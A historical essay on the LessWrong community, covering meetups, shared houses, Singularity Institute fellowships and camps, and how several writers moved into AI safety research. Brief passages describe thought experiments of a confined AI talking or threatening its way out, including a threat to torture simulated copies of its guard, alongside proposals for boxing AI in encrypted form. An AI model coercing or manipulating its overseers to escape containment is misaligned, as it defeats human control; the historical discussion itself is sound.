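*Starting a LW meet-up is easy* reduced organising a meetup to four steps: choosing a time, choosing a place that is not too noisy, announcing both on LessWrong about a week ahead, and turning up with a sign. If nobody came, the organiser would lose only a few hours, spent reading in a restaurant.

LessWrong collected meetup notices in a weekly post. *Weekly LW Meetups* (2012), from one week in November, lists meetings in Rio de Janeiro, Berlin and Washington, a Moscow session on cognitive biases, and a gathering at a sceptics' conference in Missouri. The titles of these posts name about 40 places in the last eight months of 2011 and about 55 in the same months of 2012. The real growth may have been smaller, because several of the 2011 titles name no places. The titles also leave out most groups with a fixed schedule, so New York rarely appears. From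 May 2013 the site promoted only first meetings, and by the end of that year it had announced first meetings in 19 places, including Zagreb, Saskatoon and Mumbai.

Many of these places appear only once, so the figures count attempts rather than lasting groups. In New York, the decisive change came in August 2009, when the first organiser promised to be at a particular place for at least two hours twice a month, whoever else came. Until then, the group had arranged meetings as it went along. Asking everyone which evening suited them had tended to end in no decision, but when the date was fixed, people who could not come simply said so.

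### New York

The first organiser left in April 2010 to run the Singularity Institute's programme for visiting fellows. His successor made the meetings weekly and moved most of them from a noisy diner to a private home. The group temporarily banned talk of superintelligent AI and turned from general theory to its members' own problems. From June, anyone who wanted help with their plans could ask for a session. The new organiser also began hugging people, and others took it up. In October he told everyone on the mailing list to reply or be removed.

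By early 2011 members were setting themselves weekly goals and reporting their progress to the group, and the organiser wrote that it was hard to stand up and admit failure. They also went camping, sang karaoke and danced until sunrise. The organiser said he had not believed life could be so much fun, and that others in the group reported being much happier too. People who were not enjoying themselves would have stopped coming, so this is weak evidence about how a meetup affects the average visitor.

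According to him, the members largely agreed that group discussions were enjoyable but rarely changed anyone's mind, and that conversations between two or three people were more useful. He also reported that nearly all the growth had come from members bringing friends, not from LessWrong's growing readership. The group therefore had to teach the essays to people who had not read them. One member gave a series of public lectures on the Sequences. Less Wrong NYC advertised a Saturday afternoon session in February, in a classroom on the Bowery, starting with Yudkowsky's essays on evidence and belief.

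Yudkowsky visited, was impressed, and sent the group a long letter, which he then published as *Epistle to the New York Less Wrongians* (2011). He first realised in New York how much enjoyment mattered, and he added it to his description of the whole project, writing that "the more fun we have the more people will want to join us". But Michael Vassar had worried that members might lose sight of reasoning and wonder what it offered that a fashionable diet did not. Yudkowsky shared some of this concern. He predicted that if the group grew too large and too careless in its thinking, its first serious setback would split it.

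Yudkowsky also admitted in the letter that the Sequences had a gap. He had found that people who learned to reason better often still lacked other qualities they needed, such as the ability to finish work and a little courage. When he was leaving New York, he had two subway cards with some money left on them and noticed that he was reluctant to offer them to strangers. He made himself ask, and the third person accepted. He hoped the group would find ways to teach such qualities and would measure whether its methods worked, because otherwise he thought it would end up like psychoanalysis, trying whatever sounded like a good idea.

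His advice on difficult members was harsh. He suggested spending a fixed period, perhaps four months, trying to help someone who dragged the group down. A committee of three would then decide whether to "fire" them, since one person alone might give way to pity. He said anyone who scared off newcomers, including men who made women uncomfortable, should get an ultimatum or leave at once. The last rule is sensible for any club, but the four-month limit is odd for people who had become close friends, because it treats a friend like an employee who must produce more than they are paid.

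The warning about women had a basis. The New York group had been almost entirely male until late 2010. One commenter on the letter described men "swarming" around each woman at meetups the commenter had attended, but later asked readers to disregard the comment. A man said he regularly took part in such swarms and did not know whether they were a problem. People from London and elsewhere said they had not seen this happen. When the New York organiser advised others to be careful about discussing gender in front of newcomers, he linked to an article with "PUA" (pick-up artist) in its title. A reader replied that women objected to people who portrayed them as silly and manipulative, not to frank talk about social life.

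By the summer of 2012 the group's main problem was size. In July McCabe, in *New York Less Wrong*, announced Saturday meetings in addition to the regular Tuesdays, a monthly party, a camping trip and a game of Nomic, in which the players change the rules as they go. He worried that people would stop knowing one another. Some arithmetic shows why. In a group of n people, the number of pairs who could get to know each other is

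n × (n − 1) / 2

which is 10 for a group of five and 1,225 for a group of fifty. McCabe also expected more fighting over who was in charge. In a group of ten, he wrote, leadership mostly depends on whose apartment is most comfortable, but in a group of a thousand it is a prize. He listed possible remedies, including membership fees and several smaller meetings, with an objection to each. Too many small meetings, for example, might draw the best people away from the good ones.

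One reader from outside New York understood that the group was trying to build a community but had "no idea why". Others answered that it was fun, and that good habits are easier to keep up among people who share them. Someone else thought a group would hold together better if it also had a goal. The same month, the *New York Observer* ran a report on the group.

### What people did at a meeting

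LessWrong's *Less Wrong meetup group resources* took most of its information from New York. The fullest advice was in *How to Run a Successful Less Wrong Meetup* (2012), a 33-page guide. Kaj Sotala wrote nearly all of it, under Muehlhauser's direction, after consulting more than a dozen organisers. The Singularity Institute had an interest in the guide because it had listed cultivating LessWrong and its community among its goals for raising support.

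The guide covers finding a venue, welcoming newcomers, settling quarrels and choosing activities. An organiser commenting on the March 2012 version, *[Draft] How to Run a Successful Less Wrong Meetup*, warned that assigned roles and strict topics could put people off before they had got to know one another, and Sotala added this to the text. A typical evening might combine a short talk or a discussion of an essay with a game or exercise, followed by dinner.

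Many of the exercises turn a lesson from the Sequences into practice. In the calibration game, which Patheos' *Play Along with Rationality Camp at Home!* recommended to readers at home, players choose between two answers to a trivia question and say how sure they are. They gain points if they are right and lose points if they are wrong. One scoring rule that suits the game is

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

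where p is the probability the player gave to the correct answer. Someone who says 90 percent gets 85 points if right and loses 232 if wrong. If that player is in fact right only 70 percent of the time, they lose about 10 points per question on average. By saying 70 percent instead, they would gain about 12. The rule pays people to report their real confidence, and a run of heavy losses tells them that they have been too sure.

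Zendo is a board game in which one player invents a secret rule and the others build small structures to find out what it is. As with Harry's puzzle about 2, 4, 6, players do badly if they build only what they expect to fit the rule. In the Rationalization Game, from *Help come up with better meetup activity descriptions*, players invent persuasive reasons for something they believe is false, to learn what making excuses feels like. In rejection therapy, people make requests that strangers will probably refuse, such as for a discount at a shop, until refusal stops frightening them.

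Sotala admitted while writing the guide that he had not tried most of the exercises himself. Some of them failed in practice. In Paranoid Debating, a group estimates a number while one member secretly tries to mislead the others. A participant in Boston recalled that the deceiver often knew too little about the question to tell whether to push the estimate up or down.

Lin (2012) suggested in *Proposal* that the Washington group keep a log of every meeting, and the members agreed on condition that it contained no names, since anyone on the internet could read it. The log shows that attendance averaged about 6 people at the 12 meetings from January to March 2013 and between 10 and 11 at the 9 meetings in July and August. On 13 January, seven people guessed the sizes and weights of various objects, and judged size much better than weight. Two weeks later, a plan to work out members' real goals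 from what they had done in 2012 turned into general conversation. They played games at eight of the first twelve meetings. Later in the year they swapped books, learned some Lojban (an artificial language based on logic), listened to talks on economics, and heard Hanson speak about prediction markets. A device for measuring stress did not work, and too few people came to hear a talk on the strength of materials.

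From the log, the Washington group seems to have been mainly a friendly games and discussion club whose members usually went to dinner afterwards. This was enough to keep people coming, but it does not show that they reasoned any better as a result. A reader of the guide asked whether anyone had tested the effect of meetups on happiness or on achieving one's goals. The best answer was that a few later surveys had asked about both attendance and wellbeing. Such surveys cannot separate the effect of attending meetups from existing differences between people who attend and people who don't.

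The guide reached its intended readers. *Ottawa* (2014) announced an evening in a pub where the local group would go through the guide and try some of the activities. One Washington organiser later found that most of the work was unnecessary. In *Meetup Cookbook*, maia reported that over six years of running groups in two cities, they and their spouse had put in steadily less effort, with similar results, by reusing a set of simple recipes.

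### The winter solstice

In December 2011 Raymond Arnold, a New York member who wrote on LessWrong as Raemon, held a winter solstice celebration for the group. He repeated it in 2012 and put on a larger public event in 2013. In its established form, people sing and listen to readings while the room gradually darkens. After a speech in near or complete darkness, the lights return and the songs become more hopeful. The theme is that the universe does not look after people, who have survived by learning about it and looking after one another.

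The ritual made some readers uneasy. Critics already called LessWrong a cult, and singing together in the dark was likely to reinforce that impression. A more serious objection was that ritual makes ideas feel important without giving any reason to think they are true, which the Sequences had warned against. Arnold took this objection seriously and titled one of his essays "The Value (and Danger) of Ritual". He thought people should examine an idea carefully before building a ceremony around it.

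The case in favour starts from what people lose when they leave a church. One reader of McCabe's post had been tempted to go to church just to be among people who sang together and habitually helped one another. Some experimental evidence supports the singing. In 2009 the psychologists Scott Wiltermuth and Chip Heath reported that people who had walked in step or sung in time together cooperated more in games afterwards. Yudkowsky, who distrusted imitations of religion, had written in 2009 that a good atheist hymn is just a song about something worth singing about that happens not to be religious.

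The experiments support both sides. If singing in time brings people together regardless of the words, a group can get the benefit without believing anything false. But the group would feel just as close while singing something mistaken, and a person who has sung about a great human future with their friends may find it harder to admit doubts about it later. Arnold's safeguard works for people who have thought about the ideas beforehand, but it does less for a newcomer who first hears them in a song.

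The practice spread anyway. The Washington group discussed adopting something similar in July 2013. LessWrong's *Meetups (specific examples)* now treats the solstice as a standard event, along with Petrov Day, which honours the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

### Shared houses

People who met every week in one another's homes could save time and rent by living together. In early 2011, New York members were moving into the same parts of the city and hoped that many of them would eventually share housing. The Singularity Institute's visiting fellows in California already lived together. Residents of Citadel, a house in Somerville, hosted meetings of the Boston-area group, and meetings were also held at houses in Berkeley. Nobody has a good count of these shared houses, and *Timeline of the rationality community* still lists their growth,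 especially in the Bay Area, among the subjects it has yet to cover.

A shared house solved several of the organisers' problems. It gave the group a free, quiet room, and at least a few people were certain to be there. A newcomer to the city could find friends and a place to live at the same time. People could also talk in twos and threes without arranging anything, which the New Yorkers had found more useful than a large discussion.

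The disadvantage was that residents could not easily get away from one another. Yudkowsky's advice to "fire" unsuitable members assumed that they had plenty of other places to go. Someone who has to leave a weekly discussion group loses an evening out, but someone who has to leave a house full of colleagues and close friends could lose their home and much of their social life, and perhaps put their job at risk. This makes everyone slower to complain about a housemate and makes complaints more damaging.

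Some members also dated each other. In New York, several members ended relationships in the autumn of 2010, and some began new ones within the group. In the Bay Area, a fair number of people were polyamorous, having more than one partner with everyone's knowledge. In "Polyamory Is Boring", published in April 2013, Scott Alexander wrote that polyamory had seemed strange to him until he spent time among polyamorous people, and then it seemed ordinary. In March 2023, Ellen Huet reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek* that several women alleged sexual harassment or abuse in the Bay Area community, where the same people were often colleagues, housemates and partners. Her report appeared a decade after the first houses and gives little evidence of how common such cases were in 2013, but the overlap she described was already forming then.

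### Berkeley

Berkeley attracted people because it offered work as well as company. The Singularity Institute and CFAR had their offices there, and the training camps of 2011 and 2012 brought in readers from other cities, some of whom wanted to stay. Each person who moved gave others another reason to come. By late 2011 the weekly lists included meetings in Berkeley, Mountain View and Marin County. In July 2012 McCabe used the Bay Area as his example of a community that had grown too big for everyone to know each other.

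Size and proximity did not guarantee results. In his letter to New York, Yudkowsky said he was repeatedly disappointed on the West Coast to hear that someone was making amazing progress on improving themselves, then hear the same thing a month later, but never hear that the person had accomplished anything. He advised the New Yorkers to congratulate people only for things they had done. He had also pressed for a board to decide who could stay, so that no single person could make promises out of kindness.

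The effect on other cities depended on who left. If thirty groups of ten each lost two members to Berkeley, Berkeley would gain sixty people and each group would still have eight, about the usual Sunday attendance in Washington. But if the two who left were the ones who chose the topic and booked the room, the remaining eight might stop meeting. Yudkowsky thought the number of good organisers would limit a group's growth, and good organisers were also the people most likely to interest an institute that was hiring.

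New York lost its first organiser this way in 2010 and did better under the next, so a group could survive losing an organiser if someone else was ready to take over. It also outlasted the decline of the website. LessWrong's *NYC meetup group* (2018) describes weekly meetings in lower Manhattan, still on Tuesdays. Not every loss was due to Berkeley. Vancouver's organisers changed several times between 2011 and 2013, and Gaensbauer (2014), in *Excessive Navel Gazing*, wrote that two early ones withdrew because they had become busier.

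A public service announcement listed by mingyuan and colleagues said that people planning to move to the Bay Area would find the community in Berkeley and Oakland, and that living elsewhere in the region would leave them outside it.

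## How readers and writers became AI safety researchers

Luke Muehlhauser went from reading LessWrong to running the Singularity Institute in about a year and a half. In *My Own Story*, a chapter of his book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, he recalls finding the site around mid-2010. There he first read I. J. Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion, which "ran me over like a train" because it followed from things he already believed. He spent a week looking for counterarguments and the next month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written. Then he began posting on LessWrong, was accepted as a visiting fellow, quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he started as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November.

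Few people rose that fast, but others followed parts of the same route. They read the essays, wrote something the institute's staff noticed, and spent a few weeks in Berkeley at its expense. Some then took a job at the institute, and others went on to a doctorate or another organisation.

Most of Muehlhauser's early posts were not about AI. In "The Best Textbooks on Every Subject", from January 2011, he asked readers to recommend a textbook only if they had read at least two others on the subject and could say why their choice was better. He thinks the institute promoted him so quickly because its staff saw that he changed his mind when he was wrong and acted on his conclusions.

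He also considered a less flattering explanation. He had grown up as an evangelical Christian, and a critic might say that he had lost one grand purpose and seized on another. He thought this was partly true and told readers to take him with "a solid serving of salt". Some readers of his atheism blog who had thought the Singularity was kooky still decided there might be more to it if he believed it, and followed him to LessWrong, although he had spent only a week looking for counterarguments.

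### The visiting fellows

In its report on 2009, the Singularity Institute (SIAI) called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. The fellowships began in June 2009. In May 2010, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* offered volunteers flights, room and board for stays of a week to three months. They could work on decision theory, write papers on AI risk, produce popular articles or improve LessWrong's wiki.

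The work could be haphazard. One fellow who stayed for a month taught someone to program in C, proofread other people's drafts, and helped with a grant application and the institute's annual conference. He also drafted a paper on what happens when an AI pursues a measure of success that no longer matches the actual goal.

The institute told GiveWell in February 2011 that the programme cost about $15,000 a month. That would come to $180,000 over a full year, more than a third of the institute's total spending of roughly $500,000. The institute also said the programme had "almost paid for itself" in donations, so the fellowships were evidently attracting supporters as well as researchers.

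They did produce some research. *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong reader's review of the institute's accounts, lists about ten papers and talks by staff and fellows from 2009. Peter de Blanc, one of the fellows, wrote about an agent that considers every computable explanation of its surroundings and puts no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. He showed that, under certain assumptions, the agent cannot calculate the expected value of any plan. A simplified example gives the reason. Suppose the nth explanation has probability 1/2^n, and the plan is worth 4^n if that explanation is true. The expected value is then

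(1/2 × 4) + (1/4 × 16) + (1/8 × 64) + … = 2 + 4 + 8 + …

which grows without limit. If every plan has a sum like this, the agent has no way to choose between them. De Blanc's result was a real difficulty for the advice to "shut up and multiply", and it came from inside the institute.

Carl Shulman, who worked at the institute, later admitted that it had been too optimistic about how easily visitors would finish papers. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell wanted to see achievements that people outside the community would recognise, but in 2011 he could find few.

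Getting in could also depend on persistence. One applicant heard nothing for months and had to pester the staff to learn that they did not want him. Salamon apologised and promised to let people know in future.

### The summer camps of 2011

The fellowships in that form ended in March 2011. Jasen Murray, who ran them, replaced them with a more ambitious programme. *Rationality Boot Camp* announced ten weeks of training, six days a week, for people who had read at least some of the Sequences. Participants would meditate, exercise, practise betting at the right odds and learn to draw so that they noticed details they usually missed. At the end, some would go to the Burning Man festival for "training in desert survival". The organisers planned to test different activities and keep the ones that worked.

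One reader worked out that if the days were as long as those of army recruits, the camp would take

10 weeks × 6 days × 11 hours = 660 hours

which is nearly sixteen times the 42 hours of class in a standard college course. The reader doubted that anyone had enough material to fill it and suggested trying a single week first. Others wanted to know whether they could refuse an exercise without being sent home.

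The institute ran a one-week camp first, mainly because the house it had rented came with a free week at the beginning. *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* drew 112 applications for just over 20 places, while the long camp took at most ten people. The plan had sixteen three-hour sessions. Eight were on reasoning, five on social skills such as body language and fashion, and three on existential risk. Participants could also book private meetings about careers, including research on existential risk.

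The institute said openly in the announcement that it was paying because it needed people who could train for research, give money or influence events in other ways. In the comments, one person pointed out that anyone who benefited would be much more likely to donate for the rest of their life. Someone else felt uncomfortable about a camp held to raise money. A younger reader wanted to attend but needed a way to describe the camp to their parents "without it sounding like a cult". The most popular suggestion was to call it an internship at an AI research institution.

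That August, Yudkowsky asked LessWrong for donations to hire Muehlhauser permanently. He also told readers of his Harry Potter story that the next chapter would come out early if the institute's summer appeal reached $50,000. One reader gave another $1,000 and added that "we need more Luke".

In *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI*, Yudkowsky credited Muehlhauser with helping to run a "highly successful" mini-camp, and a user called SilasBarta asked what the evidence was. The organisers answered in the comments that participants had given glowing reports, and that a survey a year later would compare them with a control group. But the control group was made up of applicants rejected in the last round. If the participants did better, the camp might have helped them, or the organisers might have picked the people with the best prospects.

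The organisers had considered choosing participants at random, but wanted the 25 people they liked most. They had recorded which rejected applicants came closest to getting in. Comparing these applicants with the participants who barely got in would have been a fairer test, since the two groups should have been similar, but it would have covered only a handful of people. A former visiting fellow added that he too had expected the experience to change his life, but that most of the effects had faded within months. The appeal now describes the mini-camp as "well-received", which the evidence supports.

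None of this shows whether the camps worked as recruitment, which needs only a few people to stay. The instructors are easier to trace into AI safety research than the students. Andrew Critch, who ran the mini-camp with Muehlhauser and Salamon while he was a doctoral student in mathematics, later did AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley.

Murray resigned at the end of the summer, according to *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, and CFAR took over the teaching. From November 2012 the institute held mathematics workshops instead, because it wanted people who could prove theorems. It ran four in less than a year, three lasting about a week and one lasting three weeks. CFAR and the institute later combined the two approaches. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* advertised the fifth of their joint summer retreats in 2019, for mathematicians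 and programmers who wanted to try research on open problems in AI safety.

### Nine careers

The table shows where some of the best-known writers started and what they did afterwards. Open Philanthropy, which appears twice, is a large grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell.

| Writer | An early post | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Carl Shulman | "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" (2008) | Singularity Institute, Future of Humanity Institute, adviser to Open Philanthropy |
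| Wei Dai | "Towards a New Decision Theory" (2009) | Independent writer on decision theory and AI |
| Stuart Armstrong | "The AI in a Box Boxes You" (2010) | Future of Humanity Institute; co-founded the company Aligned AI in 2022 |
| Katja Grace | "SIA Doomsday: The Filter Is Ahead" (2010) | Leads AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers |
| Paul Christiano | "Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI" (2010) | OpenAI; founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021; US AI Safety Institute from 2024 |
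| Luke Muehlhauser | "The Best Textbooks on Every Subject" (2011) | Directed the Singularity Institute until 2015, then Open Philanthropy |
| Nate Soares | Reviews of mathematics and logic textbooks (2013) | Joined MIRI in 2014; its director from 2015 and president from 2023 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | "A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics" (2014) | Professor at Berkeley; co-founded the research group Transluce in 2024 |
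| Victoria Krakovna | "New Organization – Future of Life Institute" (2014) | Google DeepMind |

Soares's case is the closest to Muehlhauser's. He was a software engineer at Google, and since his teens he had wanted to improve the way governments work. In "On Saving the World", from January 2014, he told LessWrong readers how arguments about existential risk had changed his plans. He worked through a list of textbooks that the institute recommended to would-be researchers, reviewed them on the site, attended a workshop and got a job. In the summer of 2015 he announced the institute's fundraiser as its executive director (Soares 2015). In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

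Both men say they changed course because of what they read, and the dates are consistent with their accounts. They are the clearest examples of people the site brought to the subject. Most of the others in the table had already been thinking about AI or the far future.

### Writers who were already at work

Carl Shulman had been part of Yudkowsky's circle since at least August 2005, when he played the guard in one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments. Yudkowsky played a confined AI that tried to talk its way out, and Shulman let it out. *Timeline of the rationality community* lists Shulman among the early contributors to Overcoming Bias. In his 2008 post there, he argued that even if engineers copied human brains into software, as Hanson expected, one project could gain a sudden lead. The first team to succeed could keep the invention secret and run many copies of its best researchers to improve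 it.

Shulman kept working on what rivals might do. In 2009 he gave a conference talk on arms control and the intelligence explosion, and in 2013 he, Armstrong and Bostrom published a mathematical model of a race between AI projects. In their model, teams that know more about one another's progress can end up taking greater risks. LessWrong gave Shulman readers, but he would almost certainly have done this work without it.

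Wei Dai had discussed such questions on mailing lists since the 1990s. His 2009 post dealt with a puzzle that another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, had described that March. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails. Paying now looks like throwing money away, but someone who decides before the toss to pay expects to gain

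½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

Dai proposed that an agent should follow the policy that would have been best to choose before it learned anything, whatever it later observes. This became known as updateless decision theory. The idea matters for AI because a machine that can rewrite itself would have a reason to adopt any policy it expected to do better. Critics answer that once you know the coin came up tails, you can no longer win the $10,000, so paying gets you nothing.

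In this case the site also helped develop the idea. Yudkowsky described the main ingredients of his own theory on LessWrong within a week of Dai's post, and the visiting fellows were still trying to make Dai's version precise in early 2011. David Chalmers, a leading philosopher of mind, reportedly thought the institute's work on decision theory was a major advance. According to *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, he was frustrated that the institute had done so little to tell academics about it. The institute's willingness to work through blog posts helped an outsider like Dai, but it also meant that most specialists didn't see the results.

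Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and had written for Overcoming Bias. In a 2010 post, he described a confined AI that tells its guard it will create millions of copies of him inside itself and torture them unless he lets it out. The AI then asks how sure he is that he is not one of the copies. The post appeared five months before Roko's and, unlike that post, was not deleted. In 2015 Armstrong, Soares, Yudkowsky and the mathematician Benja Fallenstein published "Corrigibility", a paper on how to design an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. LessWrong had helped connect Armstrong with the researchers in California.

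Katja Grace published her early argument on her own blog, and Hanson shared it with readers of Overcoming Bias as "Very Bad News". It concerns why we see no sign of other civilisations. Perhaps very few planets ever produce creatures like us, or perhaps many do and nearly all of those creatures then meet with disaster. Suppose these explanations seem equally likely at first, and that one planet in a billion reaches our stage under the first but one in a thousand under the second. The second would then produce a million times as many creatures in our position, and some philosophers think our existence therefore favours it by a factor of a million. If they are right, the disaster is very probably ahead of us.

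Grace recognised that AI is a poor candidate for that disaster, because a machine that destroyed its makers might spread through space and be easy to see. Her best-known later work is a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts asked 2,778 published AI researchers what they expected from AI. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent. Critics of AI safety research often cite the survey's low response rate, but few earlier estimates had come from anyone outside the field.

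In "Generalizing From One Example", one of his first posts, Scott Alexander warned readers against assuming that everyone else's mind works like their own. He became a psychiatrist and blogger, not an AI researcher, but in 2025 he helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how superintelligent machines might arrive.

### Christiano, Krakovna and the Boston group

Paul Christiano was studying mathematics at MIT when he suggested running a dangerous AI in encrypted form. Cryptographers had recently found a way to compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. An AI run this way could still work, but its output would be unreadable until someone with the key decrypted a small part of it. In a follow-up, he considered asking the AI only for answers that people can check, such as proofs. The method would be extremely slow, and it would not help with questions whose answers nobody can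 check.

Paul Christiano found critics and then collaborators through LessWrong. In November 2012 he attended the Singularity Institute's first mathematics workshop, and he, Yudkowsky and two other participants wrote a paper on how a reasoning system can express the truth of its own statements. He took a doctorate in computer science and went to OpenAI, where he worked on a 2017 paper in which people trained a simulated robot by repeatedly choosing the better of two short video clips. Developers later used the same basic method to train chatbots. His early posts and this work both concern how people can supervise a machine whose work they could not do themselves, though the later work draws far more on machine learning than on LessWrong.

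Victoria Krakovna was a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard and belonged to the Boston-area LessWrong group. In 2014 she founded the Future of Life Institute with Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. That June she described it on LessWrong as a volunteer organisation that met to think up projects, and said local scientists and rationalists were among those who attended. One of its plans was to bring AI researchers together to make safety a more respectable subject.

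The Boston group supplied volunteers who already knew the arguments, Tegmark supplied academic contacts, and Tallinn was by then one of the main donors to the cause. According to the institute's conversation with GiveWell, Tallinn had once spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and found nobody. In January 2015 the new organisation held a conference in Puerto Rico for people from universities, AI companies and the small safety groups. Elon Musk then gave the organisation $10 million for research, and Christiano and Grace were among the first to receive grants.

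A local discussion group helped start an organisation with far more reach than the group had. But the founders who could attract many well-known professors to a conference had built their reputations in physics and business. Without the Boston readers, Tegmark would probably still have started something, perhaps more slowly.

### Steinhardt's argument with the site

Jacob Steinhardt argued on LessWrong that its readers were neglecting much of machine learning. The Sequences had presented Bayes' theorem as the standard for all good reasoning, and many readers concluded that other statistical methods were second-rate. Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, replied in 2014 that some of those methods can get remarkable results without assuming any starting probabilities.

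One of his examples was betting on horses. Suppose you can see what N other people bet before you place your own bet. You start by trusting them all equally, and after each race you reduce your trust in each person according to how badly they did. If the most anyone can lose on a race is 1 unit, then after T races a standard version of the method guarantees that

your extra loss, compared with the best of them ≤ √(T × ln N / 2)

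With a billion people and 10,000 races, this comes to about 322 units, or 0.03 per race. The guarantee requires no theory of horses, and it holds even if the races are rigged or the bettors copy one another.

The method looks a lot like Bayes' theorem, since both multiply each candidate's weight by a measure of how well it did. But its guarantee comes from a different kind of mathematics, which the Sequences had given readers little reason to learn. This was a serious gap for anyone who wanted to make AI safe, because the people most likely to build powerful systems were using tools that most LessWrong readers did not use.

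Steinhardt has largely won this argument. In 2016 he, Christiano, Dario Amodei and three others published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which described safety as a set of problems in ordinary machine learning. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter. Most AI safety research now consists of experiments on trained models. In January 2024 Yudkowsky's institute announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over its technical research, because it no longer expected that research to succeed in time.

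But Steinhardt has also made some concessions. In his 2022 series "More Is Different for AI", he argued that large systems can behave in ways smaller ones do not, so experiments on current models may not show how future models will behave. He thought machine learning researchers underrated thought experiments, the method LessWrong relied on most, and that people who liked thought experiments underrated data.

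### How much of the field came through LessWrong

The best figures come from surveys of effective altruism, the movement to do good as efficiently as possible, which has supplied many of the field's staff and much of its money. In one of the movement's own surveys, 26 percent of people who favoured work on AI or the long-term future had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, compared with 12 percent of all respondents. By Bayes' theorem, those who had come through LessWrong were

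0.26 / 0.12 ≈ 2.2

times as likely as the average respondent to favour such work. The site may have persuaded them, or it may have attracted people who were going to care about AI anyway. Either way, about three-quarters of those who favoured this work had come by other routes.

In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose describes a survey that Open Philanthropy ran in late 2020. It invited about 200 people whom Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers thought especially promising, most of them interested in work on humanity's long-term future, and asked what had helped them reach that point. Yudkowsky's writings were among the seven strongest influences, along with Bostrom's, the philosopher Peter Singer's and the Future of Humanity Institute. LessWrong was in a second group with CFAR and OpenAI. Yudkowsky's influence is hard to separate from LessWrong's because most people read the Sequences on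 the site. Respondents also reported bad experiences or negative feelings about rationalist organisations and writings more often than about others.

The survey probably understates LessWrong's effect in its best years, because most of the influences it recorded date from about 2015 to 2018, when the site was in decline. It is also biased in LessWrong's favor. Open Philanthropy, which employed Muehlhauser, chose the respondents from people its own advisers knew, so people whom LessWrong had put off the subject for good would not have been invited.

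It is harder to say what would have happened without the site. Bostrom was already writing about existential risk, and the Singularity Institute already had a conference and rich donors. At least 13 of the 217 people in Open Philanthropy's survey had a second way in, because they had come across two of these circles independently (LessWrong and GiveWell, for example). Rose thinks the true number is higher. In *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong*, Alexander also warned against crediting the site with effective altruism, since the movement's founders had come to LessWrong from charity work.

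LessWrong probably made the most difference between 2009 and 2013, when universities offered almost no courses or supervisors on AI safety. A student who worried about AI had almost nowhere else to find reading on the subject and people who shared the concern. Starting a few years early mattered in such a small field because the early arrivals went on to hire and train the later ones.

It may have mattered even more through Karnofsky, a reader who remained a critic. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and possible benefits and deserved serious discussion. His knowledge of the subject came from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and the institute's president. He did not think donors should support the institute, but he kept reading. Open Philanthropy, which he later led, became the largest funder of AI safety research, and in 2016 it gave the institute $500,000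 despite "strong reservations" about its technical work.

Many of the leading figures in AI safety came to it by other routes. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their standard AI textbook, in 1995, by asking what would happen if AI research succeeded. They cited Yudkowsky on Friendly AI in the third edition, in 2009, but Russell had asked the question before Yudkowsky had a website. Shane Legg wrote his 2008 doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence before co-founding DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the inventors of modern machine learning, began to warn the public in 2023 after seeing what the new language models could do. When the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction that year, Krakovna and Steinhardt signed it alongside hundreds of professors and executives.

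Some people are hard to place on either side. In May 2011, Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone about whether the Singularity Institute deserved support. Dario Amodei, a young scientist who followed GiveWell's work and co-founded Anthropic ten years later, joined the call.

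## Criticism and mockery from outside

Outsiders were making fun of Eliezer Yudkowsky before LessWrong existed. On the blog Amor Mundi in 2007, Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric in California, called him a "would-be Singularitarian guru" and a High Priest awaiting the Robot God.

The novelist Greg Egan also satirized Overcoming Bias and the Singularity Institute (SIAI) in *Zendegi* (2010). Its character Nate Caplan gives his IQ as 160 within moments of introducing himself and runs a website called Overpowering Falsehood. The novel's Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project persuades a billionaire to donate his fortune in the hope that a godlike machine will make him immortal. He dies, and the project spends five billion dollars on salaries and talk. A reviewer quoted in *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* found the satire "a bit feeble" and noted that Yudkowsky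 greatly admired Egan's novels.

The most influential critics were the editors of RationalWiki, a website that debunks pseudoscience. Their article *LessWrong* covers nearly every complaint made about the site, along with some praise. It was the best-known outside account of LessWrong, although David Gerard, one of RationalWiki's main editors on the subject, also took part in LessWrong's discussions.

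Newspapers and magazines covered the community later. The *New York Observer* put the New York group on its cover in July 2012, and *Slate* wrote about the Roko affair in July 2014. Sam Frank's *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015), in *Harper's*, describes visits to Yudkowsky's institute and a CFAR workshop in the summer of 2013.

### Deference to one man

LessWrong's readers learned to reason from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, used his vocabulary, and talked on a site he controlled. Critics thought this made their agreement worth little. A hundred people who believe something because they read the same essay provide much less evidence for it than a hundred people who reached the belief independently.

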